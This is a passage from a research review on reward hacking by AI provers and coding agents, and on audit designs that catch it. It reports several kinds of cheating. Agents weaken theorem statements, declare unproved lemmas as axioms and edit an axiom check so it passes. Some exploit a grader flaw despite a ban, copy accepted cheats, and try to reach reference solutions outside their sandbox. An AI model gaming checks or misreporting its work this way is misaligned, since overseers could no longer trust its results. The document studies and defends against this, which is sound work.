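The old checks accepted 999 proofs from the unrepaired model, but 713 of these (71%) failed the stricter structure check. Of the 702 proofs they accepted from the repaired model, 203 failed. The repaired model therefore solved 297 fewer problems than the unrepaired one by the old standard, but 213 more by the stricter one. Some of its 203 failures may be legitimate proofs that broke a strict rule, but 16 more steps of training may also have been too few to remove the habit of taking shortcuts.

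Teaching a model good conduct beforehand doesn't seem to prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules or values, then trained it further on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model still cheated on new, impossible tasks.

### One per cent of the examples

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's passing attempts at many tasks. The filter that selects these attempts removes failures but keeps successful cheats, so cheats make up a larger share of the training set than of the original attempts. If the stronger model solves 60% of the tasks honestly and passes another 1% by cheating, one in 61 training examples is a cheat. On harder tasks, where it solves only 2% honestly and still passes 1% by cheating, one in three is a cheat.

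In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced such cheats into the next model. The task is the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can rewrite both. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers could always tell a real solution from a cheat.

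OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The filter kept 15,599 attempts that passed, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight smaller models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate o4-mini's accepted work before reinforcement learning. These models still began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating, but some were exploiting the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80 to 90% of problems at their peak in training, and on over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero despite training on the same examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

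So 1% was enough for some models but not all. In a further test on three small models, the researchers kept the training set at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20% of them cheats. All three began to cheat latest with the 5% set, and two of them also ended up cheating less than with the other sets.

Qwen2.5-7B learned from o4-mini's examples both to cheat and how to do it. It almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning, changed the target number. On HumanEval's ordinary programming problems, the trained models cheated differently, by storing the visible tests' answers in their programs. A judge model labelled 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions there as cheats, up from 3% before any of this training. People who checked a sample of the judge's labels agreed with them moderately to well.

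Removing the cheats from the training set at the start kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and produced the highest rate of correct answers, about 78%. This requires someone to check every example properly, but only once. Forbidding changes to the tests worked much less well. It suppressed cheating, but under the stricter wording the model stopped solving problems at all.

Another remedy is to reward a model for output that resembles good examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes training a model on the same game, with cheats in 10% of the examples. Ordinary reward training led the model to abandon the arithmetic and edit the test. When researchers added a second reward, learned from the examples, the model rarely cheated. This remedy depends on most of the examples being honest.

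### Reused lemmas and promising plans

Provers also learn from their own accepted proofs. Meituan's system collects these in each round and trains the next version on them. It also drops problems that the model has solved on every attempt for at least two rounds, and keeps those it has never solved. This saves computing time, but a cheat that worked reliably on a problem would remove it from the pool before anyone had proved it. The remaining problems would be the hard ones, where a cheat would help the most. The developers therefore apply their structure check both when they select proofs for training and when they compute the reward.

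For long proofs, the same system gives the model the statements of earlier lemmas without their proofs. Mathematicians also cite results this way, but the model then can't notice a trick in an earlier proof. If the proof that insertion preserves order uses a hidden axiom, every theorem that cites the lemma depends on that axiom too, but it appears in each theorem's axiom list. A bad definition is harder to find. If a library defines count(v, y) as 1 when v is in y and 0 otherwise, every later theorem about "same items" has the wrong meaning, even though its axiom list is clean.

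Reusing a lemma in later proofs can reveal that it is too weak, as happened with Lu and colleagues' agents. But a lemma that is too strong, or even false, makes later proofs easier, so if cheating gets one accepted, nobody has a reason to recheck it.

A cheat can also spread within a single cycle, with no further training. Bodla and Yang ran provers with a tree search, in which the model proposes several plans for a proof, writes complete proofs for each, and counts how many compile. The search then spends more attempts on plans with higher scores, which combine that count with a rating from a critic model. A cheat that compiles raises its plan's score like any other success. These are the results for the DeepSeek model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, compared with writing the same number of proofs independently:

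| Attempts per problem | Method | Apparent solutions | Left after listing axioms | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Independent | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| 32 | Tree search | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| 128 | Independent | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| 128 | Tree search | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Tree search produced more false solutions but also more real ones. With 128 attempts, the share of solutions that were false was about the same with or without it. Bodla and Yang do not blame the search, which probably amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference at 32 attempts may be chance.

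### One hundred agents and a shared library

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al.), which describes a cheat that spread through a group of agents in less than half an hour. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, one hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, some of them open conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating, on penalty of zero credit.

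In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered that the grader compared the text of a theorem but not its meaning, so a file could keep the wording and change what the symbols stood for. Using this trick, agents got the remaining 34 problems past the grader in the next 27 minutes. That was about twice the earlier rate, on the problems they had gone longest without solving, which should have looked suspicious to anyone watching.

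The researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the fault despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others, reported the fault or stopped work in protest |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working honestly until no problems were left |

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the fault, and 14 of those (37%) cheated. The overall cheating rate was low partly because the problems ran out quickly.

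According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system locked each problem to whichever agent submitted first, so an honest agent could lose a problem it was still working on to one that cheated. Some agents that switched to cheating had also seen cheating go unpunished, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". The agents that reported the fault used a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and they could not remove false proofs from the library. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

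Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing graders isn't enough, because agents can look for new faults faster and more persistently than people can fix them. That may be true in general, but Lean's Comparator, which compares a theorem together with all its definitions, is designed to reject this kind of file.

### Copying an accepted cheat

The case study had no comparison group of agents that never came across a cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments, covering 20,111 submissions, that supplied this comparison. He preregistered each one, fixing its design and analysis before running it. Most of the tasks were ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it.

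In one experiment, teams of agents worked for three rounds and could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents with an accepted cheat in their record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. 7% of agents running the same model had cheated when working alone.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of the record. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and agents working on those would be more likely both to find a cheat in the record and to cheat anyway. Vaid removed this difficulty in a later experiment by planting accepted cheats in the record himself:

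| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it. In all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

Claude models can still pick up cheats in other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated, then gave those models' accepted programs to other models as references for different tasks. With ten references from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, so a model's result in one is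 a poor guide to its result in the other. A low rate can also mean that a model couldn't make the cheat work, but that doesn't fit Vaid's Claude runs, in which the model identified and reported the faulty test.

An accepted cheat might spread because the label suggests that cheating is allowed, or because the code shows other agents how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. One sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, though they worked alone and had no example to copy. When the record contained a cheat but added that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission evidently matters, but copying remained common even after an explicit reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

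Warnings work better if they come early. When a teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record had labelled it as accepted.

The effect also sometimes carried over to a second problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second one in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem in those networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

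### Habit, pressure or imitation

These findings support three explanations of why an agent cheats: it learned the habit in training, the task left no honest way to succeed, or it copied another agent. An auditor would look in a different place for each.

The best evidence that models cheat out of habit is how differently they behave on identical tasks. The same tree search produced false solutions with one prover and none with two others, and a small change to the training examples made some previously honest models cheat at Countdown. Roth and colleagues also found that a model that had cheated in one game of Wordle almost always cheated in later games, and they call cheating "addictive". This is weaker evidence, because the model had access to its earlier games, which showed where to find the answer. If habit is the cause, one confirmed case of cheating casts doubt on everything the same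 version of the model has produced, including its work on easy tasks and any training data taken from it.

Agents tend to start cheating under pressure. The DeepMind agent that found the fault was stuck on a problem, and o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Vaid found that seeing others fail can also have an effect. When agents could see six honest teammates' failed programs, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. An auditor who suspects pressure should look hardest at late successes on problems that many earlier attempts had failed to solve. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop also helps, and it reduced cheating by OpenAI's models in ImpossibleBench.

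Imitation has the strongest experimental support, because Vaid could change the record without changing anything else. If an audit rejects a cheat after other agents have read it, they can still see the method and may copy it, so the audit should come before the system labels the work accepted or adds it to a library. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. He did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

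The causes can also reinforce each other. Hu and colleagues removed the original cheating model, then passed accepted programs along chains of agents. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, which had few honest solutions, several chains kept cheating. In some of these, cheating increased as the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

An auditor can partly separate the causes of cheating by giving the same task to fresh agents under different conditions. If the cheating stops when the shared record is empty, the agents were probably copying. If it stops when agents may hand in an unfinished result, pressure to finish probably caused it. If a fresh agent with an empty record and permission to stop still uses the same trick, it most likely learned the trick in training, and clearing the shared record won't remove it.

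## What an audit checks in each cycle

Because other agents may copy accepted work or build on it, the audit belongs inside the cycle, after the checker's verdict but before anyone labels the result accepted. A full audit has nine steps:

| Step | What happens | Premise it guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the obligation | Someone checks the statement or specification, and the system stores a copy that the agent can't change | 3, and 1 through the later comparison |
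| 2. Rebuild | The system compiles the submitted files in a clean environment | 5 |
| 3. Compare | A program compares the statement, and every definition it uses, with the stored copy | 1 |
| 4. List assumptions | A program lists axioms and placeholders and rejects any outside the permitted set | 2 |
| 5. Test the code | The system restores the original tests and runs hidden ones, and someone reads the changes | 4 |
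| 6. Review | A reviewer with no share in the work reads the result and the agent's report | 1, 2 and 4, as a second check |
| 7. Human reading | A person reads whatever machines can't judge, above all the meaning of the statement | 3 |
| 8. Record | The system stores the verdict, the reasons and a fingerprint of the exact files | 5, by tying the verdict to one version |
| 9. Quarantine | The system keeps rejected work out of libraries, shared records and training data | All five, in later cycles |

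The later steps rely on the earlier ones. Comparing statements is useless if the agent could edit the stored copy, and a list of assumptions may describe an old version unless someone has rebuilt the files. The rebuild, the comparison, the list and the test runs are automatic and take little effort, so all of them are worth running even after one fails, because a bad file may have several faults. Review takes more effort, so reviewers need to see only the files that pass.

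### Fixing the obligation before the work starts

The stored copy is useful only if the statement in it is faithful to the source. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a whole mathematical paper into Lean and checks the statements before trying to prove them. An agent writes the definitions and theorems, with "sorry" in place of every proof, and notes which passage of the paper each one comes from. A second model session, which starts without the agent's conversation, then compares the Lean with the paper. It rejects a statement if, for example, the quantifiers have changed order, a hypothesis has been added or dropped, or the conclusion is weaker. The agent can start on the proofs only after this session approves the statements. It can then add helper lemmas, but it can't change a statement.

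Milikić and colleagues compared this with a draft that skipped the review. The source paper gives a single triple of polynomials that produces every Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²). The unreviewed draft compiled, but it defined the polynomials only as functions from whole numbers to fractions. This made the theorem weaker, because most such functions are not polynomials. The reviewed version used actual polynomials and had a separate proof that their values are whole numbers, as in the paper.

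The reviewer is a language model and can miss errors, so experts confirmed the statements afterwards. In another test, the system translated and proved separate statements from an existing Lean project. It proved 81.2% of its own translations, but an automatic test could match only 75.7% of the translations to the project's versions. So in at least 5.5% of cases, the system proved a translation that the test could not match. Some of these translations may be correct but written in an unusual form.

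If the source contains a typo or omits a condition, a frozen statement may be impossible to prove, and an honest agent can't repair it. Lu and colleagues had agents write a note when they suspected a mistake in the source paper, recording the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed correction. A person then decided whether to correct the paper or repair the Lean code. The affected theorems carried a link to the note until someone settled it. The project produced 25 such notes.

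The audit's own rules need the same protection as the statement. On 20 May, one of Lu and colleagues' theorems depended on a helper lemma that still contained the placeholder "sorry", so the check on its axioms failed. An agent assigned to fix this added the placeholder to the check's list of expected axioms, which made the check pass. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later. The agents restored the list and proved the lemma, and the altered list never reached the main version of the project. Lu and colleagues recorded no other case like it. Their system also loads the reviewers' instructions from a protected version of the project, so an agent that proposes looser instructions can't have its proposal reviewed under them.

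Some obligations also limit what the agent may look up, and a written ban is not enough to enforce that. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes early runs in which agents reached the reference solutions through other folders or the internet and submitted almost identical proofs. Lwin then used the operating system to restrict file access, and allowed network traffic only to the model's provider. In a later evaluation of another prover under these limits, agents sent 425 requests to public code-hosting sites in 26 of 86 audited tasks. The system refused them all, and nobody knows whether any would have found a solution.

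### How much of the file the agent may change

The comparison with the stored copy is simplest when the agent may change very little. ProsaBuddy is a system for proving, in Rocq, that real-time computer systems meet their deadlines. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, let its agents write only the body of the proof and add imports from two trusted libraries, which the agents can read but not modify. The audit has three steps:

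1. Rocq must accept the submitted file.
2. The proof body may contain only commands that advance the proof or ask about its state. Rocq sorts its commands into seven classes, and the audit forbids the other five, including commands that declare axioms or definitions.
3. Apart from the permitted imports, everything outside the proof body must match a copy stored before the agent started.

The audit runs in a separate process, so nothing the agent did to its own Rocq session can affect the result. In the sorting task, these rules would forbid redefining count(v, y), dropping a condition or adding an axiom, and nobody would have to judge what such changes mean.

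Liu and colleagues are unusually explicit about what they trust. Their audit reads the source file rather than the finished proof term, so besides the kernel it depends on Rocq's compiler, the permitted tactics, the two libraries, the program that splits the file into commands, and the audit script. A bug in any of these could let an invalid proof through, and nobody has yet formally verified the audit.

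In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) let one AI model design tools for proving theorems in Rocq and kept the tools that helped other models solve more problems, so a tool that made cheating easier would have looked like an improvement. Their audit requires the start of the file, including the imports and the statement, to stay unchanged. It rejects axioms, unfinished proofs and any added imports, since an import can hide a new definition. It then recompiles the file alone in a clean directory and has Rocq list the theorem's assumptions, which ProsaBuddy's three steps do not include.

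The ban on imports could also make the audit reject valid proofs, because some of Rocq's standard tactics for arithmetic need an import. Viennot and colleagues solved this by loading those tactics in advance, so agents could use them without importing anything. On 244 competition problems, with two attempts at each, agents gained 99 successes and lost 5 after the change. It isn't clear how many of the 99 were proofs that the audit would have rejected before, and how many the agents found only because the tactics were already loaded.

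Lwin's audit is more permissive. Agents can add their own helper lemmas and definitions, and the audit ignores changes to spacing and comments in the statement. But it rejects any new name that changes what the statement refers to. Suppose a problem asks for the greatest element of a set, and an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set". The theorem would look the same, but any element of the set would now count as a correct answer. Under this rule, an agent in the sorting task could define its own insertion function but not its own count.

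The audit program needs testing too. Lwin wrote 15 small files, some honest and some that broke the rules, and ran the audit on them. It wrongly rejected one kind of honest file and missed one kind of redefinition. After fixing both errors, Lwin ran the audit on 1,018 files from the experiments and found no honest file that it rejected.

For code that has tests but no proof, an audit uses the original test suite in place of the stored statement. Of the designs here, Viennot and colleagues' audit of larger projects is the closest to this, although the code is still written in Rocq. The agents write their own definitions, so there is no single statement to compare. The audit rebuilds the whole project in an isolated directory, compiles a fixed test suite against it and lists the assumptions behind each test. In ordinary programming, someone also has to check the changes for special cases written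 only to pass the tests, and compare the agent's report with the record of what it ran.

### Comparing with the last accepted result

A project may inherit assumptions from its earlier authors. Lwin tested agents on 100 proof tasks from existing software projects, and in 12 of these a proof can pick up a forbidden axiom from a lemma already in the project. With Claude Opus 5 at its low effort setting, the agents solved all 100 tasks by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of the proofs used no forbidden axioms. The reference proofs for the other 11 depended on the same axioms, so the agents had not introduced them. An audit that checked only the current list of axioms would have wrongly attributed them to the agents.

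It is therefore useful to look at the change as well as the total. Write D(now) for the assumptions behind the current result and D(last) for those behind the last accepted version. Then

new assumptions = D(now) ∖ D(last),

where ∖ means "in the first set but not in the second". If this set is empty, the agent has nothing to explain. Otherwise each item in it needs a reason that someone with the authority to do so has approved. The inherited assumptions still have to appear in any claim about the result.

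An audit should compare each submission with the last *accepted* version, not the previous submission. If an audit rejects a file because of an added axiom and the agent resubmits it with the axiom still there, a comparison with the previous submission would show no change. The audit should compare placeholders by name as well as by number, because an agent that fills one gap and opens another leaves the total unchanged.

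Statements need a stricter rule, because small changes add up. In one cycle, the AI might add the hypothesis that a list has no repeated items, and in the next, that the list has at most a thousand items. Each version is close to the one before it, but the changes together leave out most of the task. So the audit should compare the statement with the original copy in every cycle, and that copy should change only when a person approves a correction.

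An increase can have a good reason, as when Lu and colleagues restored their intended statements and the number of placeholders rose. Their project's 68 assertions about axioms and 228 about unproved steps run whenever it compiles, and compilation stops if one fails. They don't cover hypotheses, so Lu and colleagues added other checks as they noticed new problems:

- From late April, a program compared the terms in each hypothesis with those in the theorem's conclusion. A large overlap suggests that the theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove.
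- From 9 May, an agent that introduced a structure to bundle intermediate facts had to show how to construct one, use it in a required step, or list the missing work as a task.
- From 11 May, a program searched the theorems that represent results from the paper for words such as "assumptions" or "bridge", which agents often used in the names of unproved steps.
- From 20 May, another program looked for theorems that the project's plan marked as complete although their names or comments suggested otherwise.

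Lu and colleagues later ran the finished word search on old versions of the project. It flagged 63 theorems on 6 May and none after 11 May, the day it began to block changes. However, a lemma that some of the flagged theorems relied on was proved only later. The search can show only that agents have stopped writing certain words, so they also had reviewers read the mathematics.

A result can also need a new audit even when the agent has done nothing, because Lean and its library change. In September 2026 the organizers moved PutnamBench to a newer version of Lean, and Lwin rechecked 672 accepted proofs. 502 still compiled, and the other 170 failed because some tactics now behaved differently. An agent that could edit only the proofs repaired all 170 for about $90, and Lwin then checked again that each statement was unchanged and each axiom was permitted.

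### Reviewers with no share in the work

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attempt to build the simplest prover that still performs well, and even this prover includes a reviewer. One model proposes a proof, and the system inserts it into a temporary copy of the file and compiles it. If the file compiles and has no placeholder or added axiom, a second model reviews the proof, checking whether the statement is unchanged, whether the proof contains a placeholder, and whether anything else is wrong. If the reviewer finds a problem, the system adds its comments to the notes for the next attempt.

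This design relies mainly on the model to catch a changed statement. A program would do that more reliably, since it can't overlook a missing condition in a long file. Requena and colleagues suggest adding an existing tool for stricter verification, which would free the reviewer to look for problems that programs are bad at detecting, such as a definition with an odd meaning.

After the automatic checks, each of Lwin's reviewers starts a new session and compiles the submitted files itself. The reviewer sees the task and the files but not the agent's reasoning or earlier reviews. This separation matters because an agent's account of its own proof can be persuasive even when the proof is wrong. Under Lwin's instructions, approving a broken proof is the worst outcome, while "rejecting a sound one merely costs a round".

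On PutnamBench, the reviewers approved 662 of the 672 accepted proofs in the first round and the other 10 in the second. On the 100 software tasks, with the same model at a lower effort setting, they approved 71 in the first round and the rest within four. The number of rejections isn't a count of cheats, because a reviewer may reject an honest proof or object to something minor. On PutnamBench, the reviews cost an average of $1.20 per problem, about a quarter of the total. The reviewers worked in separate sessions but came from the same family of models as the agents, so both may have the same blind spots.

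Even a correct review has no effect if nobody has to act on it. When one of Lu and colleagues' agents submitted the lemma about projectors that ignored the measurement it was supposed to approximate, an automatic reviewer warned about it in advance, but the warning didn't block the change and the faulty lemma went into the project. In another case, an agent defined an operator as the expression it was supposed to equal, and no reviewer noticed for 29 days.

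A person does the last check. Reading a whole project of this size would take far too long, so Lu and colleagues used the automatic checks to reduce what people had to read. They exported the main theorem and every definition it depends on to one file that needs only Mathlib. Lean's Comparator confirmed that the project proves the theorem in that file. The original paper's author who checked the statement also went through the definitions with the team, down to Lean's basic notions. An automatic check warns if the exported statement later changes.

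### Recording the verdict

A verdict is useful only if it is clear which file it applies to. In some of Lwin's earlier experiments, agents reused the same folders, and in 5 of 97 cases the stored proof was not the one the agent had submitted. Lwin now records a *digest*, a short code computed from a file's contents, which almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. The system accepts a proof only if the automatic checks and the reviewer approved a file with the same digest as the stored one.

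The record also has to distinguish a rejection from a check that never happened. Expired logins and similar errors produced 229 false failures in Lwin's experiments. In one group of tasks, the system recorded every theorem as unproved when no model had done any work, because it had graded the original files with their placeholders. A run that used no computing time at the model's provider now counts as interrupted and can be restarted.

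Between mid-May and mid-July, Lu and colleagues ran three groups of checks 4,113 times on proposed changes to their project, and 49 runs failed. Timeouts and other technical faults caused 42 of these failures. The other seven were caused by the work itself, six of them by theorems that the plan listed as complete despite a comment marking them as unfaithful. Those seven are about 0.17% of all runs, but agents and reviewers had found and repaired most faults before these checks ran, so the low rate doesn't mean that the agents rarely made such mistakes.

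Most of these systems give the agent the reasons for a rejection, which it needs to correct its work. This is safe for a rule such as "only the three standard axioms", because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone get around it. But if the reasons reveal which input failed a hidden test, that test is no longer hidden, and the auditor should replace it.

The rejected file is more of a risk. Requena and colleagues' prover gives the agent its last attempt along with the reviewer's comments, which is sensible when the proof has an honest mistake. But if the attempt was a cheat, the agent now has a working example of it. In Vaid's experiments, agents often copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had rejected it. It seems safer to give the agent the reason for the rejection and any parts that passed on their own, and to keep the trick out of the agent's notes, the shared library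 and the training data. The auditor should still keep the file somewhere the agents can't read, as evidence in case the same trick appears again.

### The six designs side by side

The designs differ mainly in emphasis. ProsaBuddy and the system by Viennot and colleagues rely on strict rules that a program can enforce. Milikić and colleagues focus on the statement, and Lwin focuses on the link between a verdict and a file. Lu and colleagues' audit is the most complete, but it developed over two months of work on one theorem and needed experts.

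| Design | What it checks | What it trusts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requena and colleagues | Compilation, placeholders and added axioms; a model checks that the statement is the same | Lean and the reviewing model | A program that compares statements |
| Lwin | The frozen statement, new names, axioms, a separate review and the file's digest; for some tasks, a second kernel | Lean, the sandbox and the benchmark's statements | Whether those statements are right; a reviewer from another family of models |
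| Liu and colleagues | Compilation, the commands in the proof, and everything outside the proof | Rocq, two libraries, the permitted tactics and the audit's own software | Whether the lemma means what its authors intended |
| Viennot and colleagues | The start of the file, forbidden commands, a clean rebuild and the list of assumptions; for projects, a test suite | Rocq, its standard axioms and the tests | A reviewer; any requirement of a project that the tests miss |
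| Milikić and colleagues | Each statement against its source before the proof; then the build, placeholders and axioms | Lean and the reviewing model, with experts afterwards | Mistakes in the source itself |
| Lu and colleagues | Axioms, hypotheses, names, the plan and every proposed change; then Comparator and an expert reading | Lean, Comparator and the experts | A human reading of every intermediate lemma |

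The designs for proving a given statement assume that the statement is right, so they guard premise 3 only if someone has already checked the statement. All six designs are for proof assistants, and none would be enough for an agent that edits ordinary software and then summarizes its work. The main risks there are that the agent writes special cases to pass the tests or misreports what it did.

### Three cycles of the sorting task

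Suppose a user wants a sorting function with a proof. The specification requires the output to be in order and to have the same items as the input, and it has passed the two quick checks described earlier, with [2, 2] and the empty list. The system stores the specification, the definition of count(v, y) and the list of three permitted axioms where the agent can't change them. The agent can see one test, which requires the output [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2]. A hidden test requires [1, 2, 2] for [2, 1, 2].

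In the first cycle, the agent writes a program that removes repeated items. It can't prove the condition on items, so it deletes that condition from the statement and proves only that the output is in order. Lean accepts the file, the visible test passes, and the only axiom is the permitted `propext`. The agent reports that the proof is complete. Comparing the statement with the stored copy reveals the missing condition, and the program fails the hidden test by returning 1, 2. The system rejects the file without paying for a review. The user then replaces the hidden test with another list that has repeats.

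In the second cycle, the agent restores the condition and writes a correct insertion sort. It proves that insertion adds exactly one copy of a number, but it doesn't prove that insertion preserves order. Instead, it declares that lemma as an axiom called `insertion_preserves_order`. The statement now matches the stored copy and the program passes every test. But the list of assumptions contains the new axiom, which nobody approved, so the system rejects this file too.

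The axiom happens to be true and the program is correct, so the tests found no errors. The user could keep the program if it is labeled as a tested but unproved sort, but the proof obligation stays open. The agent can carry the program and the finished lemma into the next cycle, but the axiom doesn't go into the shared library, where any later proof about sorted lists could have used it.

**An honest result.** In the third cycle, the agent proves the missing lemma by considering where the new item goes: before the first item, somewhere later, or at the end. The audit gives these results, next to those of the earlier cycles:

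| Check | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rebuild | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Statement and definitions | **"Same items" missing** | Match | Match |
| Axioms | `propext` | **`propext`, `insertion_preserves_order`** | `propext` |
| Hidden test | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Separate review | Not run | Not run | Approved |
| Verdict | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The reviewer sees the stored specification, the submitted files and the agent's report, but not the two rejected attempts. It rebuilds the proof and finds the report accurate. The user doesn't need to read the proof or reread the specification, because the comparison has shown that the specification is the one they approved at the start. The system records the verdict with the digest of the files.

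If the agent later tidies the program, even by rewording a comment, the digest changes and the automatic checks have to run again. If the user then asks for a faster sort, the audit compares the new version with the accepted one. The new proof may well need `Classical.choice`, which is on the permitted list but was not used before. The agent would have to give a reason for using it, and "Mathlib's lemmas about lists use it" would probably be enough.

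## How much the audits catch, and how often to run them

An audit can miss cheating or flag honest work. Its *detection rate* is the share of cheating results that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of honest results that it flags. Comparing two statements or listing axioms takes almost no judgement, so these checks rarely go wrong within their narrow task. Hidden tests and AI judges do make mistakes, and to measure how often, researchers need results that they already know to be honest or cheating. Establishing this is slow, so most measurements use a few hundred results or fewer.

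### Hidden tests, AI judges and edited files

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on EvilGenie, using programs that the agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI wrote for 154 contest problems. The detectors were a set of up to ten held-back tests per problem, AI judges that read the finished programs, and a log of every change to the test files. People then reviewed whatever a detector flagged.

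The paper's tables show 14 confirmed cheats. Three of them failed even the visible tests, so a checker would have rejected them anyway. Hidden tests exposed seven of the other 11, but also flagged seven programs that weren't cheats: three heuristics, three honest programs that were too slow, and one that overlooked an unusual case.

The alarm for edited files did not reliably show whether a program worked. Gemini deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), always after writing a correct solution. It apparently did so because it was trained to tidy up. It also altered the script once, which the reviewers counted as cheating, but that program was correct too.

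The AI judges did better. GPT-5 missed two of 12 cheats by Codex and Claude Code (or two of 11, judging by the other tables) and wrongly flagged three of nearly 300 honest programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge couldn't see the tests, so a program written to pass the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake.

These detection rates are probably too high, because people only spot-checked the programs that no detector had flagged. NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its tool reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the cheats that the tool missed. UK AISI estimated how many cheats its monitor misses by running it on ones that people had found by hand, but those are probably easier for a monitor to find too.

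### Judging sessions side by side

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, avoided this problem by having Claude Opus 4.5 produce long coding sessions, some honest and some with a deliberately subtle cheat. Software engineers then checked the sessions. The benchmark, published in January 2026, has 517 sessions, 268 of them with a cheat.

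When models judged one session at a time, the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 45%. When it saw up to ten sessions together, it scored 63%. The paper calls this score a "detection rate", but it isn't the share of cheats caught. For the cheating sessions, it is

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged sessions that really contain a cheat and R is the share of cheats that the judge flagged. The final score averages this with the same quantity for the honest sessions. On this mix of sessions, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 50%. A judge that flagged one cheat in eight and never accused an honest session would score about 45%, though its alarms would be far more useful than the coin's. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this when it judged sessions alone, with no false alarms and very many misses.

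Comparison probably helps because a judge who sees only one session can't easily tell a trick from poor engineering, and the other sessions show what ordinary work looks like. It helped more when most of those sessions were honest. Judges were best at identifying tampering with tests and worst at identifying cheats that depend on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to pass a session if the user had accepted the work or if the agent had been open about its shortcut. This is a good reason to hide other people's approval from reviewers.

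### AI judges of formal statements

Catching a weakened theorem requires a different kind of judge, one that compares the meaning of statements. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a system that reports how much of a paper a Lean project has formalized. For each definition or theorem in the paper, a program finds up to 20 candidate Lean statements, and an AI judge decides whether any of them has the same meaning. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete, and an item counts as "Formalized" only if it passes both checks. The judge isn't given the result of the proof check and can't change it, so a bad judgement can't cause an incomplete proof to be reported as complete.

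Two people classified 98 items from three projects, and two models then judged every item three times:

| Judge | Items classified correctly | "Formalized" verdicts that were wrong | Truly formalized items recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.8% | 17.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5% | 0% | 52.4% |

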